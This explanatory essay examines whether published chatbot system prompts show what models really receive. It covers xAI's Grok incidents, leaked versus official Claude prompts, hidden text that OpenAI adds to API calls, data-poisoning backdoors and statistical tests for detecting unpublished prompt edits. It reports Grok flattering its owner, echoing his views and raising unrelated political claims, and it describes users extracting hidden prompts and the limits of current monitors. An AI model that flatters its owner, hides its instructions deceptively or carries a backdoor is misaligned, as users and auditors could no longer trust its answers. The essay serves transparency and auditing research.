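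Grok's system prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk, and it told Grok to look for sources representing all parties. This helped outsiders set aside the simplest explanation, that xAI had told Grok to consult him. Willison thought Grok had most likely inferred that it should do so because xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI. A differently worded question supports his reading. When a user asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, Grok gave a longer answer based on a range of sources. However, xAI's post-mortem on the bot, posted the same day, showed that unpublished text could also reach a model.

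xAI accepted that there was a problem. By 13 July it had added a comment to the prompt saying that relying on its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the underlying model. On 15 July it announced further changes and linked them to GitHub. Willison (2025) picked out a new line requiring Grok's responses to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

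A separate commit addressed how Grok 4 responded when users asked for its surname. Because it had none, it searched the web and found the meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". xAI told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and later added ", even when asked" to the instruction. Readers could see the problem, the new instruction and its later revision in one place.

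These were also the easiest changes for xAI to publish, because it had made them deliberately and wanted credit for them. A chatbot's words can be misleading evidence of its instructions. On 11 July xAI blamed old instructions for the posts in which Grok had used the name "MechaHitler", but four days later it blamed a web search for Grok 4's use of the same name.

### November: praise for Musk

In November 2025 Grok began to rank Musk above nearly everyone. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that it called him fitter than LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird*, a report from that week, adds that it called him funnier than Jerry Seinfeld and better at resurrection than Jesus Christ. Many of the posts soon disappeared. Musk wrote that people had manipulated Grok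 by "adversarial prompting", which means wording questions to trick a model into giving answers its makers don't want.

*Grok's Founder‑Flattering Answers Lead to Deletions and System‑Prompt Change*, a summary on the news aggregator Particle.news, states that xAI responded by changing the prompt on GitHub to limit Grok's use of older posts by Musk and xAI. That order of events is doubtful, because the repository's last recorded change is dated 18 November, while the report on Grok's "worship" carries a photograph taken on the 19th and describes posts from the preceding day or so. xAI may therefore have published the new text before the praise attracted attention, perhaps as part of its update for Grok 4.1.

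If so, the published prompt already discouraged Grok from relying on Musk's statements when it was calling him "the single greatest person in modern history". Either the model failed to follow the instruction, or something else, such as the new model's weights or text outside the published files, counteracted it. Readers can't tell which from the repository, and xAI did not immediately comment.

Musk's explanation was easier to check because people had asked Grok many of their questions publicly on X. The Daily Beast found that many of the questions were open-ended and that Grok appeared to praise Musk without being asked to. Some users probably did try to provoke it once the posts had spread, but that doesn't explain why Grok flattered Musk in reply to ordinary questions.

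## How much of what the model receives does a published prompt show?

The July 2025 code change brought back an instruction that was missing from Grok's published prompts, and a published prompt can leave out much else. Besides the user's messages, a chatbot's model receives fixed instructions, values that software fills into a template, descriptions of the tools it can use, stored memories and search results, and text that the developer's servers add. The chatbot's answer also depends on the model's weights and on filters that check messages before or after the model handles them.

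| Part | Example | Would a published prompt show a change in it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions | The rule that Claude may not fill out a user's ballot | Yes, if the developer publishes the version in use and keeps it up to date |
| Filled-in blanks | The date and time in Claude's prompt | No, it shows the blank but not the value |
| Tool descriptions | Rules on when to search the web and how to cite the results | Only if the developer publishes them, which Anthropic doesn't do for its chat apps |
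| Memory and search results | A stored note about the user's job, or a web page the chatbot has just read | No |
| Text added by the server | A warning that Anthropic sends Claude when software flags a message | Rarely; Anthropic names its warnings without giving their wording |
| Filters | A safeguard that sends a question to a different model | No, though a prompt may mention that the filter exists |
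| Weights | The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users | No |

### Rules outside the published text

Even the fixed instructions are only partly visible when a company runs several versions of them. The published prompt for Claude Opus 5 includes a rule on medicine for children that tells Claude to look up the product's label if web search is available, but Anthropic uses this version only in chats with search turned off. The company probably reuses such passages across versions. If so, many edits to the search version would also appear in the published one, but an edit made only to the search version would not.

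In September 2026, Willison compared two published prompts and found a rule that had apparently moved out of the published text. The prompt for Claude Fable 5 let the model end a conversation with an abusive user after a single warning. The prompt for Fable 5.1 did not mention this, and according to a summary generated by the OpenAI model that tracks changes for Willison's repository, new text had replaced the procedure. But when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the chatbot described a detailed procedure in which it would try several times to redirect the user, then give a clear warning, and end the chat only if the abuse continued.

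Fable 5.1 said these rules came from blocks of text added after the core prompt, depending on which features are switched on. It listed other blocks for memory, past chats, web search, citations and file creation. Chatbots can invent such explanations, and Fable 5.1 might have learned the rules in training. But the procedure it described differs from the one in Fable 5's prompt, so it wasn't just repeating the old text. Its account also fits Anthropic's later statement about unpublished versions. Anyone who relied on the two published prompts would have concluded, probably wrongly, that Anthropic had dropped the rule.

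Willison (2025) had noted the same gap a year earlier in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*. He wrote that Anthropic published "most of" its chat prompts, and he had to use leaked copies to discuss the instructions for tools. Those instructions can affect a chatbot's political answers as much as the core prompt does. For example, the line that told Grok in February 2025 to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump would fit easily into the description of a search tool.

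A published template does not show what software fills into its blanks, and a 2025 test found that Grok's answers could change while the published text stayed the same. The blanks are a smaller gap for Anthropic, since prompts such as the one for Opus 5 have little to fill in besides the date.

Memory makes the running prompt different for each user. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude's memory changed on 10 July 2026 from a summary updated once a day to separate entries that Claude reads and updates during conversations. Anthropic could not publish these entries without exposing users' private information. Search results change even faster, and the developer doesn't write them. For example, no xAI file contained the web pages that led Grok 4 to give its surname as "MechaHitler".

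Servers can also insert text after a conversation has begun. Opus 5's prompt lists six reminders, including "cyber_warning" and "ethics_reminder", that Anthropic may send when a classifier (a program that sorts messages into categories) flags something or another condition is met. The prompt describes the purpose of only one, which Anthropic adds to the user's message in long chats to help Claude keep to its instructions. According to the prompt, Anthropic never sends reminders that loosen Claude's restrictions. An outsider who obtained a leaked reminder could check it against that rule, but could not check whether Anthropic had changed its wording.

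Developers can publish the text that their software inserts during a conversation. In April 2026, OpenAI's coding tool Codex gained a command that keeps the model working until it reaches a goal or runs out of budget. Willison traced the feature mainly to two prompt files, which Codex inserts automatically at the end of a turn. Because Codex is open source, anyone can read those files and follow changes to them.

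### How official and leaked Claude prompts compare

The largest attempt to measure what companies leave out is *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026), from the University of Piraeus in Greece. The study merged four public collections of system prompts, gathering 407 files from 62 vendors in June and July 2026. The files covered chatbots, coding tools and other products, and came to 370 distinct documents after allowing for near-duplicates. Only 31 of the files were official, all from Anthropic's archive. Users had extracted or reconstructed the rest.

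A simple program split each prompt into paragraph-sized blocks and sorted them by vocabulary. It assigned 58% of the words to instructions for tools and procedures, and about 5% to safety policy. Patsakis and colleagues conclude that leaked prompts resemble configuration files more than statements of a company's values.

For five Claude models, they could compare an official prompt with a leaked one:

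| Model | Words in official prompt | Words in leaked prompt | Share of official text found in leaked prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |
| Average | 3,080 | 20,215 | 76% |

The official prompts are between an eighth and a fifth as long as the leaked ones. If the leaked copies are accurate, someone who reads Anthropic's archive sees only a small part of the instructions in these chats. The proportion probably varies between chats, because turning on more features would add more blocks of text.

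The last column shows containment, the share of all runs of five consecutive words in the official prompt that appear word for word in the leaked one. Fern's instruction from the invented example earlier, "Give the main positions on disputed political questions", has eight words and so four such runs. If a leaked copy had "leading" in place of "main", only one of the four runs would still match, and containment would be 25%.

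The measure divides the shared runs by the number of runs in the official prompt, so the extra length of the leaked one does not lower the score. Jaccard similarity, a symmetrical measure the researchers use to find duplicates, would be misleading here because it divides the shared runs by all the runs in either document. Even if a typical official prompt appeared in full inside the leaked one, its Jaccard score would be only about 15%.

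Containment of 76% to 94% for four of the models is good evidence that the prompts Anthropic published are a real part of what Claude receives. The study can't rule out that some collectors copied the public part from Anthropic's own pages while reconstructing a leaked prompt, which would weaken this evidence.

Containment can stay high even if someone has added text to the prompt. If they inserted a new sentence between two official ones, only the four runs that crossed the join would stop matching, so the score would barely change. The new sentence would join thousands of other words that have no official counterpart.

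Sonnet 4.6's score of 38% is harder to interpret, and Patsakis and colleagues flag it as an outlier without explaining it. Changing one word can break five runs, so about 360 scattered one-word changes, or one word in eight, could produce a score that low. The leaked copy might also come from a different date than the published prompt, or from a version that Anthropic doesn't publish.

The collectors' own editing is another possible cause. Ásgeir Thor Johnson maintains *System Prompts Leaks*, the largest of the four collections. *Claude's System Prompt* (2025), a blog post about an earlier Claude model, includes a message in which he says that he posted several files to make the prompt more "human-readable", that one file was closest to the original, and that getting Claude to write out its prompt involves "various complications". Such tidying would lower containment even if the copy was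 accurate in substance.

The official and leaked prompts also differ in subject. On average, the program classed 34.5% of the words in the official prompts as safety policy and 17.1% as tool instructions. In the leaked prompts, the averages were 8.9% for safety policy and 57.2% for tool instructions.

Even so, the full prompts appear to contain more safety text than the published ones. Multiplying the average shares by the average lengths gives roughly 1,100 words on safety in an official prompt and 1,800 in a leaked one. The words on tools rise from about 500 to about 11,600. Anthropic publishes most of the general rules on behaviour, and the unpublished text is mostly tool instructions, with some further safety text.

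Tool instructions can be strict. Across all 407 files, Patsakis and colleagues found 4,725 lines with emphatic words such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL", of which 639 concerned the use of tools and 56 harmful content. Many of the tool rules are probably technical and of little interest to the public, but a reader who sees only the official prompt can't tell which of them affect the substance of an answer.

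Patsakis and colleagues also measured how much prompts change over time. In Anthropic's archive, each new Sonnet prompt added or removed about 1,300 words, and each new Opus prompt about 1,400. In a series of leaked Claude prompts covering a similar period, the figure was about 15,000. They advise against concluding that 90% of the changes happen out of public view, since two leaked copies may differ because users extracted different portions or had different features switched on. Without official copies of the tool instructions, outsiders can't separate Anthropic's edits from errors in the leaks.

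The researchers used another program to check their sorting program on 48 blocks, and it was right on 35, including four of six each for tools and safety. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, although errors of that size are unlikely to explain a shift from 17% to 57%. Nobody has verified the leaked texts, and the study did not test whether the extra instructions change Claude's answers.

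All five pairs also come from one company, Anthropic, and its ratio of published to unpublished text may not apply to other developers. The four collections contained no comparable official archive from any other company. xAI's repository might have supplied a second case, at least for the Grok models of 2025, but the researchers did not use it as an official source.

### The instructions OpenAI adds to API calls

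When a company calls someone else's model through the API, its own system prompt may not hold all of the model's instructions. Willison (2025) gives evidence of this in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*. On 15 August, a few days after OpenAI released GPT-5, he sent it the prompt "current date" through the API. It gave the correct date, which a model can't get from its weights. When he added the system prompt "speak french", it gave the date in French, so his instruction had not replaced the text that supplied the date.

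The test is good evidence that OpenAI's software added the date, but it is less certain what else the software added. Willison reported that another user, Tommy Hughes, had got GPT-5 to produce a longer text that described the model as an assistant accessed through an API and set its "desired oververbosity" to 3 on a scale from 1 to 10, unless the developer or user asked for a different length. Willison could not extract this text himself, but when he asked GPT-5 about its "oververbosity" without mentioning a number, it replied that the setting was about 3 out of 10. He also found similar wording in older leaks from ChatGPT, and thought Hughes's copy was probably accurate.

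A developer posted another copy, also dated 15 August, in *TO OPENAI*, a complaint on the company's forum. It lists a knowledge cutoff of October 2024 and includes an instruction for GPT-5 to avoid heavy formatting unless someone asks for it. OpenAI's published format for its gpt-oss models also begins with a knowledge cutoff and the current date, which makes this copy more credible.

These additions can interfere with a developer's own instructions. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, another forum thread, a developer describes testing appointment-scheduling software. To get repeatable results, the developer told four models to treat 6 February 2026 as the current date. GPT-5.2 and two Google models did so. GPT-5 mini answered 12 February, with the explanation that it was following a system message that conflicted with the developer's instruction. OpenAI ranks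 its own instructions above the developer's, so this is the behavior the model's training was meant to produce.

Another user in that thread posted what appears to be the hidden text for GPT-5.2. It instructs the model to be warm, honest and direct, to avoid flattery and to leave out emojis, and it lets developers override these defaults. If the copies are accurate, OpenAI's hidden instructions for the API expanded between the two models to cover tone as well as format and length. An edit to this text, approved or not, would affect every product built on the model, but the companies running those products would not see it in their own prompts.

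OpenAI has since documented part of this. Its developer guide, *Using GPT-5.5*, advises removing the date from prompts because the model already has it, in Coordinated Universal Time. The guide also describes a setting for answer length, which defaults to "medium". It does not quote the text that supplies the date or mention instructions on tone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* does not mention any text that the company adds. Developers still depend on leaks for the wording of the text that supplies the date.

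OpenAI had discussed the issue with developers before, over GPT-4o mini. *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI* includes a reply, written on the company's behalf, confirming that OpenAI added a sentence about the model's knowledge cutoff to the end of its system message. The writer explained that the model made more mistakes about recent events without the sentence, and that OpenAI could not count on every developer to read the documentation and add it. The writer called the failure to document the addition "a miss" and offered to suggest a page listing all such additions.

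This is a reasonable defence of adding text, since many developers would rather have a model that works without extra effort, but it does not justify keeping the text secret. Willison wrote that he would be much more comfortable with a hidden prompt if he knew exactly what was in it. In 2025 xAI published the text it places ahead of other companies' instructions, which shows that a company can disclose it.

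### Filters and weights

Filters can change which answer a user gets without changing any prompt. The safeguard that redirects some Fable questions to Opus 5 acts in under 5% of sessions on average, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in Opus 5's prompt, and it sometimes catches harmless requests. If Anthropic made the filter stricter, more Fable users would get answers from Opus 5, and both models' prompts could stay the same. Readers know about this filter only because Anthropic chose to explain it to the model.

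The weights determine most of what a chatbot does, including how it responds to the prompt. Anthropic tested Opus 5 in its chat app with a system prompt and through the API without one, and found that the prompt's safety instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Readers can therefore learn something about Claude's safety from a published prompt, but they also need to know how the model behaves without it.

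Tampering with weights is also harder to trace than editing a prompt. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that security tools can flag a change to code, whereas harmful examples slipped into the training data become part of what the model learns. They cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger phrase) in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Publishing the system prompt would not reveal such a backdoor.

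Banerjee and Aarne consider a general political bias the least worrying case, because ordinary tests of a model's answers can reveal it fairly easily. A backdoor is much harder to find, because the model answers normally until someone uses the trigger.

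## Can outsiders tell whether the running prompt matches the published one?

Outsiders can sometimes show that a published prompt is broadly the one in use, but they can rarely rule out a small edit because they can't see the running prompt directly. They can ask the chatbot to recite its instructions and compare the result with the published text. This can be done in chat apps, but the recited copies contain errors. Outsiders can also send the chatbot many questions and use statistical tests to look for a change in its answers. These tests can detect very small changes, but researchers have built them for APIs, and outsiders can't tell from the result whether the prompt, the weights or the servers changed.

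### Comparing copies from different users

A language model that makes up its instructions will usually make up different ones each time. If ten people independently ask a chatbot for its system prompt and get the same thousand words, the model is probably copying text from its context.

Ten matching copies are weaker evidence than ten independent sources would be, because they all come from one model. If the model tends to skip a heading or shorten a list, every copy may have the same gap. The text may also come from somewhere other than the running prompt. Anthropic's and xAI's prompts are on the public web, so a chatbot with web search can find the published version and repeat it, and a newer model may have been trained on an older version. Turning off search prevents the lookup, but the model could still repeat text from its training.

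Copies also contain mistakes. In a January 2026 study, the prompt recovered from Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.89 for similarity to xAI's published text, and few of the study's recovered prompts were word for word. An unauthorized edit may be a single sentence, smaller than the ordinary errors in a copy, so a difference between one copy and the published prompt is poor evidence of tampering.

Outsiders can learn more by comparing the copies of the prompt that different users get from the chatbot. Suppose a user of Fern, the invented chatbot, gets a copy with a line about elections that isn't in the published prompt. The model might have made the line up. But if twenty users find it in the same words on 7 October, and none of twenty copies from the day before has it, the model is unlikely to have made it up.

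Showing that a line is absent from the running prompt is harder. Asking the model for several copies guards against random omissions. If each copy had a one in ten chance of missing a given line, three copies would all miss it only once in a thousand. But whoever adds a line can also tell the model to leave it out of any copy, and if the model obeys, every copy will lack it. Models don't always obey. In February 2025, users got Grok to reveal its instructions despite an order never to display them.

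The system prompt can also differ between users for ordinary reasons, such as their settings or a staged release. If an edit has reached only 1% of accounts, one person who asks the chatbot for its prompt every day may never see the edit. If 300 people each ask once, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of them will.

### Grok 4 Heavy's refusal

A chatbot may also refuse to recite its prompt, and it can be very hard to establish why. Willison reported that in July 2025 Grok 4 Heavy refused to recite its prompt to a subscriber. When the subscriber asked whether it had refused because the prompt contained explicit instructions not to reveal it, Heavy answered "Yes." Sometimes it began to write out parts of the prompt and then stopped.

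The model's "Yes" is weak evidence of a secrecy rule because the subscriber had supplied the explanation in the question.

A screenshot from another user fitted both of Willison's harmless explanations. When that user worked around the problem, Heavy produced a text that introduced it as "a curious AI" and listed its abilities. This seemed to support the display bug explanation, but Heavy might instead have found the regular Grok 4's prompt by searching the web.

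Even a confirmed secrecy instruction would have been weak evidence of tampering, since xAI had an ordinary reason for the one in Grok's February prompt, according to Babuschkin. A published prompt for Heavy would have helped more, because outsiders could have compared it with the text in the screenshot and looked for the instruction themselves.

### How log-probability tracking works

Statistical tests don't require the chatbot to reveal its prompt. The most sensitive one uses log probabilities, numbers that some APIs return along with the answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

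Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities. For example, 50% becomes about −0.7 and 5% becomes about −3. The calculation uses everything in the model's input, so an edit to the running prompt should usually shift the probabilities even if the model writes the same word.

To monitor a model, the researchers send it the letter "x", ask for a single token in reply, and record the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These figures vary slightly even when nothing has changed, because a server processes several users' requests together and may send successive requests to different chips. The researchers therefore repeat the request and compare averages. With invented figures for Fern, and only three tokens, the comparison might look like this:

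| Possible first token | Monday's average | Tuesday's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X" | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0.4 |
| "Hello" | −2.0 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| "It" | −3.0 | −3.5 | 0.5 |

The average difference is 0.5. To find out whether chance could produce a gap that large, the software pools Monday's and Tuesday's responses, splits them into two groups at random and recalculates the difference, repeating this many times. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give a difference of 0.5 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the researchers conclude that something changed between the two days.

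Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on five small models whose weights anyone can download. They made 58 altered versions of each model by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year for each model, compared with $146 for an established test that compares written answers.

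None of the altered versions had an edited prompt. The researchers expect their method to detect prompt edits, among other changes, and they cite the Grok incidents of 2025 as a reason for monitoring. Their expectation is reasonable, since the prompt feeds into the same calculation. But the experiments don't show how much one sentence added to a prompt of thousands of words would change the figures.

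### Four months of hourly checks

Chauvin and colleagues also used the method on commercial services. They queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is an address where a provider offers a particular model through its API. From over 1.7 million responses, they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints belonging to seven providers, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. They found one at xAI's 14 endpoints, in Grok 4, and none at OpenAI's 19.

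In June and July 2025 the researchers asked some of the providers what, if anything, had changed. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. So the researchers had no confirmation that any alarm was correct. The method also can't distinguish a new prompt from new weights or new hardware.

A published prompt history could make such alarms easier to interpret. In 2025 xAI published the text that it placed ahead of other companies' instructions in API calls. If an alarm for Grok's API came within an hour of a commit to that file, the commit would be the most likely cause. If no commit came near the alarm, either something other than the prompt changed or xAI edited the prompt without publishing the edit. An outsider wouldn't know which, but could ask xAI that specific question. Anthropic's archive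 would help less because its entries are dated only by day and don't cover the API.

Providers can also make this kind of monitoring difficult. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, return log-probabilities, although all the xAI models available there do. On 24 September 2025 OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive, but it still allowed them on its own API. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the "x" requests and keep answering them as before.

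### Tests that need only the chatbot's words

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking) that needs no log-probabilities. It relies on temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the most likely token, but for some inputs two tokens are so nearly tied that tiny variations in the calculation decide between them, and the answer varies between runs. A small change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two answers disappears.

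To find these inputs, the software sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. The researchers found at least one such input for 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. In a separate trial set up before that search, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog from the hosting company Together AI confirmed one of them. The company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. As with log-probability tracking, the controlled experiments altered weights, not prompts.

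Work on resellers gives more direct evidence on prompts. Many customers reach models through other companies' services, and a dishonest reseller could substitute a cheaper model. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) test for substitution by asking the model five questions, each with a fixed set of options such as letters, numbers or colours. Models tend to favour particular options. The researchers ask each question 50 times and compare the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source. Their estimated costs for four models range from $0.003 to $0.048 per check.

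They then kept those four models the same and changed their settings in up to 26 ways, including new system prompts. The results varied a great deal:

- The test flagged GPT-6 Sol in every audit under all the large changes they tried on it, which included giving it a persona and telling it to prefer certain options.
- It flagged DeepSeek Flash in at least 99% of audits after moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lowercase.
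- Minor changes to Claude Sonnet 5.5, such as a neutral system prompt, triggered the test in at most 31% of audits.
- Some of the large changes to Claude and DeepSeek never triggered it.

These alarms are mistakes for a customer who suspects a reseller of swapping models but correct detections for someone looking for prompt edits, and the test gives the same alarm for a swapped model as for an edited prompt. Its sensitivity probably also depends on the subject of the edit. An instruction to choose the first option will affect answers to a multiple-choice question, while a line about South African politics may not change which colour a model prefers.

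Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, tested a one-line edit to a system prompt. They had Meta's Llama 3 write 3,000 fictional book reviews with its normal system prompt, and another 3,000 with an added line that told it to ignore what followed and called it "the darkest and saddest LLM ever". For a third set, the line said "brightest and happiest" instead. A program scored the emotional tone of each review from −1 to +1. The average was 0.58 with the normal prompt, 0.42 with the sad line and 0.48 with the happy one.

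Each review looked unremarkable on its own, but differences that large across 3,000 of them were very unlikely to be due to chance. The happy line also made the reviews gloomier. An outsider who saw only the scores would have known that something had changed, but might well have guessed the new line wrong.

### Testing for a particular prompt

These tests mostly compare a service with its own past behavior or with a trusted source. To check whether a published prompt is in use, an outsider needs to know how the model would answer with only that prompt. This is possible with an open-weight model, because anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

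In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), Zhu, Ye and colleagues asked the service 100 ordinary user questions, once each, and asked their own copy of the model each question 100 times. They scored every answer by how likely the model was to choose those words, then ranked the service's answer among the 100 from their copy. If the service runs the same model in the same way, its answers should be spread evenly across the ranks, but if they bunch together, something about the model or how it is run differs.

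The researchers tested two open-weight models with three secret prompts each, all of which told the model to drop its restrictions. They varied the share of requests that got the secret prompt from none to all. Averaged over that range, the detection rate was between 86% and 90%. These prompts were drastic, and a subtler edit would be harder to find. Still, if a service uses an open-weight model, someone could load the developer's published prompt into a local copy and use the same method to test whether the service is running it.

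Nobody outside Anthropic can run their own copy of Claude to check, because the company doesn't release the weights. An outsider could instead send the published prompt to Claude through the API and compare its answers with those in the chat app. The answers would probably differ even if the prompts matched, because the app adds unpublished text and may use different settings. Chats with search, memory and other features turned off would give the best chance of a fair comparison. Even then, matching answers wouldn't rule out a small edit, since Miao and colleagues' test missed minor changes to Claude in at least 69% of audits.

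### Which checks work on a chat app?

All the studies of statistical tests ran them through APIs or on the researchers' own computers. The incidents at xAI mostly involved a bot that posts replies on X, where users can't set the temperature or see log-probabilities.

| Check | What it needs | Have researchers tried it on changed prompts? | Usable on a chat app? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing users' copies | A chatbot that will recite its instructions | Yes, by comparing recovered prompts with published ones | Yes |
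| Log-probability tracking (Chauvin and colleagues) | Log-probabilities from the API | No, only on altered weights | No |
| B3IT (Chauvin and colleagues) | Control of the temperature | No, only on altered weights | No |
| Multiple-choice questions (Miao and colleagues) | A few hundred answers and a trusted reference | Yes, with results that vary by model | Possibly, against the app's own earlier answers |
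| Tone and other features of text (Dima and colleagues) | Thousands of texts | Yes, on one model | Possibly, against earlier texts |
| Ranking answers (Zhu and colleagues) | A local copy of the model | Yes, with drastic prompts | Only if the weights are public |

The tests marked "possibly" need only text, but they are hard to run well in a chat app. Memory and past chats can influence the answers, so the tester would have to switch them off and start a new conversation for every question, or 250 conversations for one multiple-choice check. The prompt also contains the date, so it changes every day even when no one edits it. A test sensitive enough to detect one added sentence might also detect the new date.

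### How many conversations would it take?

Many edits affect only some conversations. If an effect appears in a share *p* of them, each random conversation misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent conversations all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 95% chance of seeing the effect at least once requires that probability to fall to 5%, which takes about 3/*p* conversations when *p* is small.

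Grok's faulty update of July 2025 was live for 16 hours. The last column below gives the pace needed to collect the sample in that time.

| Conversations affected | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of one sighting | Pace over 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | One every 33 minutes |
| 1 in 200 | About 600 | One every 96 seconds |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | Five a second |

A few volunteers could manage the first of these. The second would take an organised group or a program, and the third is far beyond what outsiders could do by hand. A company's own staff would be in a better position because they can search users' existing conversations.

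In the table, one sighting is enough to reveal an edit, as it was when Grok brought up "white genocide" in reply to a question about baseball. But many edits would only make an existing kind of answer more common. Suppose Fern normally sides with one party on half of all political questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an outsider would need about 90 answers from before the edit and 90 from after it. To detect a rise to 55%, they would need about 1,600 of each. Dima and colleagues found a similar limit when they mixed texts from two models. Using word counts, they usually detected a difference of 3 percentage points in the mixture with 11,000 texts, but missed a difference of 1 point even with 22,000.

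Choosing the right questions can greatly reduce these numbers. If an edit affects every conversation about South Africa, and those make up 1 in 200 of all conversations, someone who asks about South Africa will see the effect at once. Outsiders can do this only if they suspect the right subject. Asking about the right subject doesn't help with an edit that takes effect only when a user types a particular phrase.

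The chance of catching a temporary change also depends on how often outsiders check. One check a day at a random time would catch a 16-hour change two times in three, because 16 hours is two-thirds of a day, and a one-hour change one time in 24. Checks every 12 hours would always catch the 16-hour change. These figures assume that each check is thorough enough to detect the change's effect. If the daily check is a single random question and the edit affects 1 conversation in 200, the chance of catching the 16-hour change falls to 1 in 300.

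### False alarms

Frequent checks can produce many false alarms. Statistical tests often use a 5% threshold, so they wrongly report a change in about 5% of the cases where nothing has changed. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints every hour, which comes to 4,536 checks a day. At that threshold they could have expected roughly 227 false alarms daily.

They used a much stricter rule. Their software compared each 24 hourly readings with the next 24, and reported a change only if the difference was large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations (a measure of ordinary variation) above the endpoint's usual level. This probably removed nearly all the alarms due to chance, but it makes short changes harder to detect. A 16-hour edit would fill at most 16 of the 24 readings, so the measured difference would be at most two-thirds of the real one. B3IT's rule would have missed Grok's faulty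 update altogether, because the researchers counted only changes that lasted at least four days.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a standard statistical problem in which a monitor has to balance false alarms against the delay in detecting a real change. An outsider who wants to catch an edit within hours has to accept more false alarms or collect more data.

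How much to trust an alarm also depends on how rare real changes are. *One Token Is Enough* (Brückner, 2026) describes a test that identifies models from single-token answers and is wrong 7.3% of the time at the threshold where its two kinds of error are equally common. That figure is for telling models apart, but it can serve as an example. If real changes happen 0.86 times a year, as in the four-month study, 1,000 daily checks would include two or three of them. The test would probably catch those but also raise about 73 false alarms, so only about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

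Repeating the test makes an alarm more reliable. If the errors are independent and the change is still in place, about 28% of alarms that occur twice in a row would be genuine, and about 83% of those that occur three times in a row. A tester would therefore do better to rerun the test immediately than to accuse a company based on one result.

Repeating a test doesn't remove alarms that have a real but innocent cause. Zhu and colleagues found that an older test flagged one company's copy of a Mistral model every time because the company's software left out a space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, the test flagged the copy 21% of the time. The missing space didn't trigger Zhu and colleagues' own test, but that test flagged two commercial copies of a Llama model in 96% and 99% of trials. Those copies probably did differ from the original, though nothing suggests that anyone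 had tampered with them.

Large developers have similar faults. The B3IT paper cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A test sensitive enough to catch an unauthorized sentence in the prompt could also have reacted to those bugs, and an outsider with only the test result could not have told which was the cause.

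## Can publication confirm that a rogue employee made a change?

Publishing a system prompt cannot, on its own, confirm that a rogue employee changed it, because the text doesn't show who wrote or approved it. But publication can make some false explanations harder to give.

### Three accounts of a bad prompt

Suppose Fern, the invented chatbot, begins to praise one political party, and Example Labs blames a rogue employee. The company may be right that someone added a line to the system prompt without approval. But a manager may have approved the line and disowned it when users complained, or a software fault may have added it, for instance by loading an old file.

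Real cases can fall between a rogue edit and one that management ordered. An employee might act alone, hoping to please the boss. An executive might order an edit and tell staff to skip the review, and the company could then truthfully call the edit unauthorized under its own rules. For assigning blame, it is still a change that management wanted.

A piece of evidence helps to choose between two accounts only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the size of the effect:

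odds after the evidence = odds before it × (chance of the evidence if an employee acted alone ÷ chance of it if a manager approved)

The table applies this to Fern, starting from even odds. All the percentages are invented.

| Evidence | Chance if an employee acted alone | Chance if a manager approved | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example Labs publishes a corrected prompt | 95% | 95% | 1 to 1 |
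| Example Labs shows its own approval record, with no approval for the line | 90% | 60% | 3 to 2 |
| An outside firm's copy of the record has no approval for the line | 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 |

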